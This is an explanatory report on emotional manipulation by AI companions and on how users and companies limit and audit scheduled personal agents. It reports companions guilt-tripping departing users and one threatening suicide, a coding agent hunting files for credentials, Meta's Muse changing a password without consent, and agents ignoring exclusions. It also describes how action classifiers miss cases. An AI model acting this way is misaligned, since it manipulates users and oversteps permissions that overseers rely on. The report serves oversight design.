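De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in short chats, ended each chat with a goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies did this on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, so developers can avoid this behavior.

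The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell. The reply varied at random:

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages from the user |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
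| Grabbing the user's arm, in the text | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the last reply, and anger led some people to answer the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Three-quarters of those who sent another message repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. The effect was small, an extra minute and a half, and participants had only just met the chatbot.

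Interviews suggest that longer relationships can be worse. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Some companions begged for love, claimed to need care or started unwanted sexual conversations. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, but the chats are better evidence than memory alone.

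These findings concern companions, and De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT. Carol doesn't say goodbye after reading a briefing, so her agent has no farewell to exploit. The closest equivalent would be when she cancels a job or ignores the agent for a week. If it replied, "Before you delete this, there's something you should know about your insurance," it would be using the hook that worked best in the experiment. The warning might also be true and important, in which case an honest agent would tell her in the same message when the policy lapses.

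### Rules written for companions

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, sets disclosure and safety requirements for companion chatbot platforms. As enacted, it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts those used only for certain purposes, such as customer service or some productivity work. An agent that only handles Carol's bookings would probably fall outside the law. A general assistant that also keeps people company is a harder case, because the exemption requires that a chatbot be used only for the listed purposes.

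In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It also asked makers of general assistants, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, for information about their chatbots' role as companions. The inquiry does not by itself create rules for companion apps or general assistants.

Feng and colleagues object that SB 243 focuses on making sure users know they are talking to an AI. Their participants already knew, and knowing didn't weaken their impression that the agent had a life of its own. Virginia has considered a different approach. Its legislature referred two chatbot bills for study in 2026, and the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from JCOTS, the state's technology commission, lists a focus on design features over content as one of its principles. A rule based on that principle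 could cover an app that pleads with users not to leave. It would be harder to apply to P10's agent, because she set the timer and connected the tools herself, and the company that supplied the model may never have known that the agent had pen pals.

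## How much latitude should the agent get, and which limits hold?

P10 chose most of the limits on her agent herself. Carol also has to choose limits for hers, although the company that sells it has already set some.

### Four separate settings

Carol's standing instructions can give the agent latitude over topic, method, timing and power to act. Topic is what it works on, and method is how it does the work, including which sources and tools it uses. Timing is when it contacts her. Power to act is what it can change in the outside world, for example by sending a message, paying a bill or deleting a file.

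| Job | Topic | Method | Timing | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. briefing | Carol chooses | Mostly the agent | Carol chooses | Reads and reports |
| "Pay every supplier's invoice under $200 on Fridays" | Carol chooses | Carol chooses | Carol chooses | Spends money |
| Watching for a used Yamaha | Carol chooses | The agent | The agent | Reads and reports |
| "Look into something useful each night" | The agent | The agent | Carol chooses | Reads and reports |

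Some mistakes in these settings do much more harm than others. A dull topic wastes two minutes of Carol's morning and a badly timed message interrupts a tuning, but a payment to the wrong supplier may be impossible to recover. So she can let the agent choose its topics as long as it has little power to act on them.

An agent that is free to choose how it does a task can end up taking actions the user didn't authorize. Suppose Carol asks for a comparison of insurance quotes and the agent can't log in to the insurer's website. It might search her email for a password and use it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case, in which a coding agent hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials instead of asking.

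### Where scheduled agents fall on an autonomy scale

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is or which tools it has. An agent with nothing but a calculator can run unsupervised all day, while a very capable one can stop for feedback at every step. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

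1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user about preferences and direction.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the user can watch and has an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

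An agent that asks Carol before each payment is at level 4. Her briefing looks like level 5 while it runs, because the agent finishes before she wakes up. But she can rewrite the instruction before the next run, so over a month she is more like a consultant.

The scale fits self-directed tasks less well. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and their levels describe what happens after it. Carol made her request months ago, and the agent has picked a new subject every night since. The level shows how often the agent comes back to her, but not who chose the subject. Their proposed test is also hard to apply here. It gives an agent increasing help until the agent reaches a set success rate, and "something useful" has no agreed measure of success.

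*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) focuses on action. Its levels are, in order: only observing, recommending, acting after approval, acting alone within bounds, and delegating to other agents. The nightly investigation would be at the second level and the Friday payments at the fourth, but this scale doesn't cover topic or timing either.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy. That makes sense for payments but helps less with reliance, because people can rely too much on an agent even at the lowest level, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes.

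### What the current products allow

OpenAI's Dots are freest to choose their own topics when they have no assignment, which is also when they can do the least. A dot with no assignment can read the sources its user has connected and save private notes. Its research tools can't directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins or control a browser, according to OpenAI help pages quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Users can write custom rules to loosen or tighten what a dot does on its own, but neither those rules nor the dot itself can lift these restrictions.

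The limits are looser for assigned work, when the dot has its own browser and a cloud computer whose screen the user can open at any time. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026) reports that the dot can't change an account password without the user's direct involvement. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that in December, US Plus subscribers also got a feature for making purchases inside ChatGPT, which needs their approval.

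The private notes are the gap in this design. At launch, users couldn't view or edit individual memories, and disconnecting an app didn't erase what a dot had already saved from it. Suppose a dot reads an email in which Mr Hale mentions trouble with his bank, and notes that he may pay late. A week later Carol asks it to fill a canceled appointment, and it offers the slot to everyone except him. The dot only read her mail during its research, but the note it saved influenced a task she assigned. A read-only agent can also leave her insurance out of every report.

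Anthropic's Duet asks for approval before it pays, signs a document or deletes a file. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* also lists sending messages, while Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) lists only potentially sensitive messages. If only those messages need approval, Duet could confirm Mr Hale's appointment with only an automated check.

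The approval request is a card that shows the action, the destination and the content, including the recipients. It sits outside the model, so an instruction hidden in an email can't approve the action. Payments and new accounts need approval every time, and background routines follow the same rules. Duet won't trade securities, move money between bank accounts or access someone else's account even if the user approves. It also has instructions never to share passwords or full card numbers, even when asked.

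Carol can veto only what Duet puts on a card. If it overlooks an overdue invoice, no card appears. She also can't watch it work, since Duet couldn't yet show users its browser at launch, according to Clubic's *Claude Duet, l’agent IA d’Anthropic qui prépare vos journées de travail*.

Meta's Muse also contacts its user when it needs approval, but that only helps if the right actions require approval. Before the launch, Muse changed a tester's password without consent, Clubic reports. Other companies can also impose limits. Shortly after Muse came out, a large online retailer blocked it from its shopping site, citing privacy and security risks, according to The Indian Express. Carol couldn't lift that block through her settings, though it protects the retailer more than it protects her.

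Google's Gemini Spark starts unprompted work only from schedules and monitors its user has set up. That limits its topics more than Dots' open research does, but only if the user writes specific instructions. With a daily schedule to "deal with anything urgent", the agent chooses the topic itself, and in the US it can also make calls and payments.

### Limits in prompts and limits in code

Carol can write "never email clients" in her standing instructions, or she can connect her mailbox without giving the agent permission to send. The written rule works only if it is still in the context window, the model interprets it correctly, and nothing else in the text outweighs it. Without permission to send, the model can still write a request to send an email, but the software won't carry it out.

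The difference matters most for an agent that runs often. Suppose the model follows the written rule on 99.9% of heartbeats. At 48 heartbeats a day, the agent runs 4,320 times in 90 days, so Carol could expect about four forbidden emails. Removing the permission prevents all of them, unless the agent can reach clients some other way, such as through a form on their website.

A limit that appears to be enforced by code may only be a request for permission. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the folder where the user started it. But according to Anthropic's documentation, a command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. To restrict commands, the user has to turn on a sandbox, a closed-off area that the operating system enforces. Even these limits sometimes fail. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort on agent safety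 into restricting what agents can do, and it reports that many of its most surprising security failures involved those restrictions.

Software can enforce a limit only if it can detect a violation. It can block messages, or hold them until 8 a.m., but it can't judge whether a subject is worth Carol's time. Limits on actions and timing are therefore good candidates for code, while limits on topic have to depend on written instructions. Method falls in between, because Carol can restrict the agent to certain websites, but no setting ensures that it compares two insurance policies properly.

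### Why approval requests lose their value

With an approval request, the software stops the action and a person decides whether to allow it. This protects the user only if that person reads the request, and the best evidence on whether people do again comes from programmers.

Users approved 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that the study was measuring their response to it, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

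The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Having a person review everything as well would have added very little to the automated check, because the testers caught only six commands that it missed. Together the two would have caught 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers had no files of their own at risk. Carol may also find it easier to judge "Pay $180 to this supplier" than a line of code. But if she gets thirty of these cards a day, she will probably stop reading them closely too. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" for Duet and plans to keep adjusting how often the agent asks for approval.

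One remedy is for the agent to ask about larger decisions. Claude Code can show its whole plan before it starts, and users reject 39% of those plans, which suggests that they read them. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because it is dangerous. Carol could have her agent collect the week's proposed appointment changes into one list for Sunday evening. She would then make one careful decision instead of fifteen quick ones, but a client who wrote on Monday would wait six days for an answer.

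Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes another option, in which users set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". If Carol always allows reading the calendar and blocks deleting, the remaining cards will mostly concern things she cares about.

### How well the automated check works

Like Claude Code, Duet checks the agent's actions with a classifier, a model that sorts them into allowed and blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and a malicious email can't influence them directly.

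The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage then reasons about the blocked actions and lets most of the harmless ones through, so only 0.4% of harmless actions stay blocked. It also lets more bad actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

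In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Carol's agent could make the same mistake if she writes "sort out Thursday", which may or may not authorize it to cancel the school. For such cases, Anthropic instructs the classifier that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise."

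This norm also makes sense for self-directed tasks. Carol's request to look into something useful allows the agent to choose a subject, read about it and report, but not to act on what it finds, for instance by giving an insurer her phone number to get a quote.

The classifier's block rate is a poor measure of its usefulness. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a team that also uses the classifier for unattended jobs, such as compiling daily notes. About 10% of the team's sessions included a block, which the article takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 25 harmless actions would still have about a 10% chance of including at least one block.

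After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. In a scheduled run with no user present, it ends the process. A false alarm could therefore leave Carol without her nightly report, so the software should show her why it is missing.

### From a loose assignment to a bounded one

"Investigate something useful each night" leaves almost everything open. On a bad night, the agent might read a newsletter, write 900 words about soundboards and sign Carol up for a webinar on the subject. A bounded version could read:

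> Until April 30, investigate one question each night that could save me money or stop me missing a deadline in my tuning business. Leave out marketing and my health. Use my calendar, my business email, and the websites of insurers, suppliers and the tax authorities, but only read them. Write at most 200 words, with links. Start by saying why you chose this question. If nothing is worth my time, say so and list what you checked.

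The last safeguard isn't in the text. The software stores this wording where the agent can't edit it, and loads it at every run.

| Clause | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Topics chosen out of habit | Mixed, from related experiments | Misses useful surprises |
| Excluded topics | Subjects Carol doesn't want | One discouraging example | May exclude something important |
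| Sources | Stale or unreliable information | Indirect | Misses news from elsewhere |
| Read-only access | Scope violations | Follows from the design, if the tools really can't write | Carol has to do the follow-up |
| Length cap | Long reports that nobody checks | Not tested for this use | Cuts caveats |
| Permission to report nothing | Filler | One informal trial of a similar instruction | The agent may give up too easily |
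| Stated reason | Wrong guesses about Carol | Not tested, and the reason may be false | A sentence of reading |
| Expiry date | An assignment that outlives its purpose | Not tested | The job may stop at a bad time |
| Original text at every run | Drift through summaries and self-editing | Plausible, with partial support | The agent can't improve its own assignment |

A clear purpose has the most research behind it, although the results differ. Strong wording nearly eliminated drift in the simulated stock fund. In the municipal folders, asking agents to see what needed doing changed little for nine of ten models. Those models were mostly small or old, so Carol's agent would probably respond better, but she should still check.

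There is less evidence on exclusions. When the AI Village asked its agents to avoid writing documents, Claude Opus 4.1 complied for two days and then went back to writing them. An exclusion can also make the agent leave out something important. If a client posts an angry review of Carol's work, an agent told to exclude marketing might classify the review as marketing and omit it.

The source list makes it more likely that Carol can check a claim, and it means the agent reads text from fewer strangers. The agent will still read some, because anyone can email her. In the study where people judged agents' reminders, they accepted reminders more often when the agent had first looked at a relevant file, but the study didn't test a fixed list of sources.

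Permission to report nothing works against the purpose clause. An agent may use that permission to avoid work every night, as many of the municipal agents effectively did. Having the agent list what it checked makes this easier to detect.

The agent's stated reason is useful mainly because it can reveal a false assumption. If a report begins "I chose this because you're giving up concert work", Carol can correct the agent's notes. She shouldn't treat the reason as a record of how the model chose, since models can state the right goal and still act against it.

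The expiry date prompts Carol to ask whether she still needs the report. The agent could remind her a week before so that the report doesn't stop suddenly. Without an expiry date, a job can easily run for years because nobody gets around to deleting it.

Reloading the original text works best in a fresh context. When researchers rewrote models' instructions partway through a conversation, some models kept following the old ones. Carol's agent might likewise read her original wording but still imitate the three weeks of bad reports that follow it. A fresh context avoids this, but the agent then needs at least a list of past topics, or it may investigate the same insurance policy every night.

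Some researchers would object to this design. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should be persistent entities with their own identities, and that they have to keep learning after release because no central training can anticipate a particular user's world. The point about learning is fair for Carol's clients, whom no company knows, but the agent can learn that Mrs Ortega prefers a phone call without being able to rewrite its own purpose. Carol can let it update its notes freely and suggest changes to the assignment, which take effect only if she accepts them.

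A longer list of rules gives the model more chances to break one. Suppose the model follows each of nine written clauses on 97% of nights, independently of the others. It would break at least one of them on 24% of nights. Software can enforce five of the nine: the source list, read-only access, the length cap, the expiry date and the reloading. With only four left for the model to follow, it would break at least one on about 11% of nights.

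Nobody has tested the whole combination. Carol could compare the two versions herself by tossing a coin each evening for two months to decide which one runs, then noting a week after each report whether she had used it. About thirty nights of each version would be enough to reveal a large difference, such as using 50% of one version's reports and 15% of the other's, but not a small one.

### A monthly check

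Even a bounded assignment can drift, and Carol can stop reading the reports, so a monthly check should cover both problems. She can do it in three parts, using her own copy of the original assignment because the agent may have changed its copy.

In the first part, she compares a sample of the month's reports with that text. She should pick the dates at random, since the agent might pick its best work and she will more readily remember the reports she liked. Five reports are enough to find serious drift. If 40% of the month's reports are off the assignment, a sample of five will include at least one of them 92% of the time. If 10% are off the assignment, the chance is only 41%, and checking ten reports would raise it to 65%. Carol should therefore keep her notes from earlier months and look for a trend.

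The second part is a check for omissions, which she can't find by rereading the reports. For the nightly investigation, she can use her own paperwork to list every deadline and renewal in the next three months, then search the reports for each one. For the briefing, she can read a full day's mail and calendar before she opens the briefing itself. If six items matter each day and the agent misses 10% of them, checking one day has a 47% chance of revealing at least one omission, and checking three days has an 85% chance.

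In the third part, the agent keeps running for those three days, but she leaves its briefings unopened until the evening and plans each day from her calendar and inbox. At night she compares her plan with the briefing to see what she and the agent each missed. Anything urgent that only the agent caught may have to wait a few hours, so she should avoid a week with concerts. If she struggles on the first morning but manages well by the third, she was probably out of practice. If she is still missing appointments on the third day, she should do more of the planning herself the following month.

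The whole check might take an hour and a half a month. If the agent saves Carol ten minutes on each of twenty working days, the check uses up almost half the time saved, so she may prefer to do it in full every three months and only compare the reports in between. She should also repeat the check whenever the company changes the model or adds a tool. Feng, McDonald and Zhang apply the same principle to their proposed autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.
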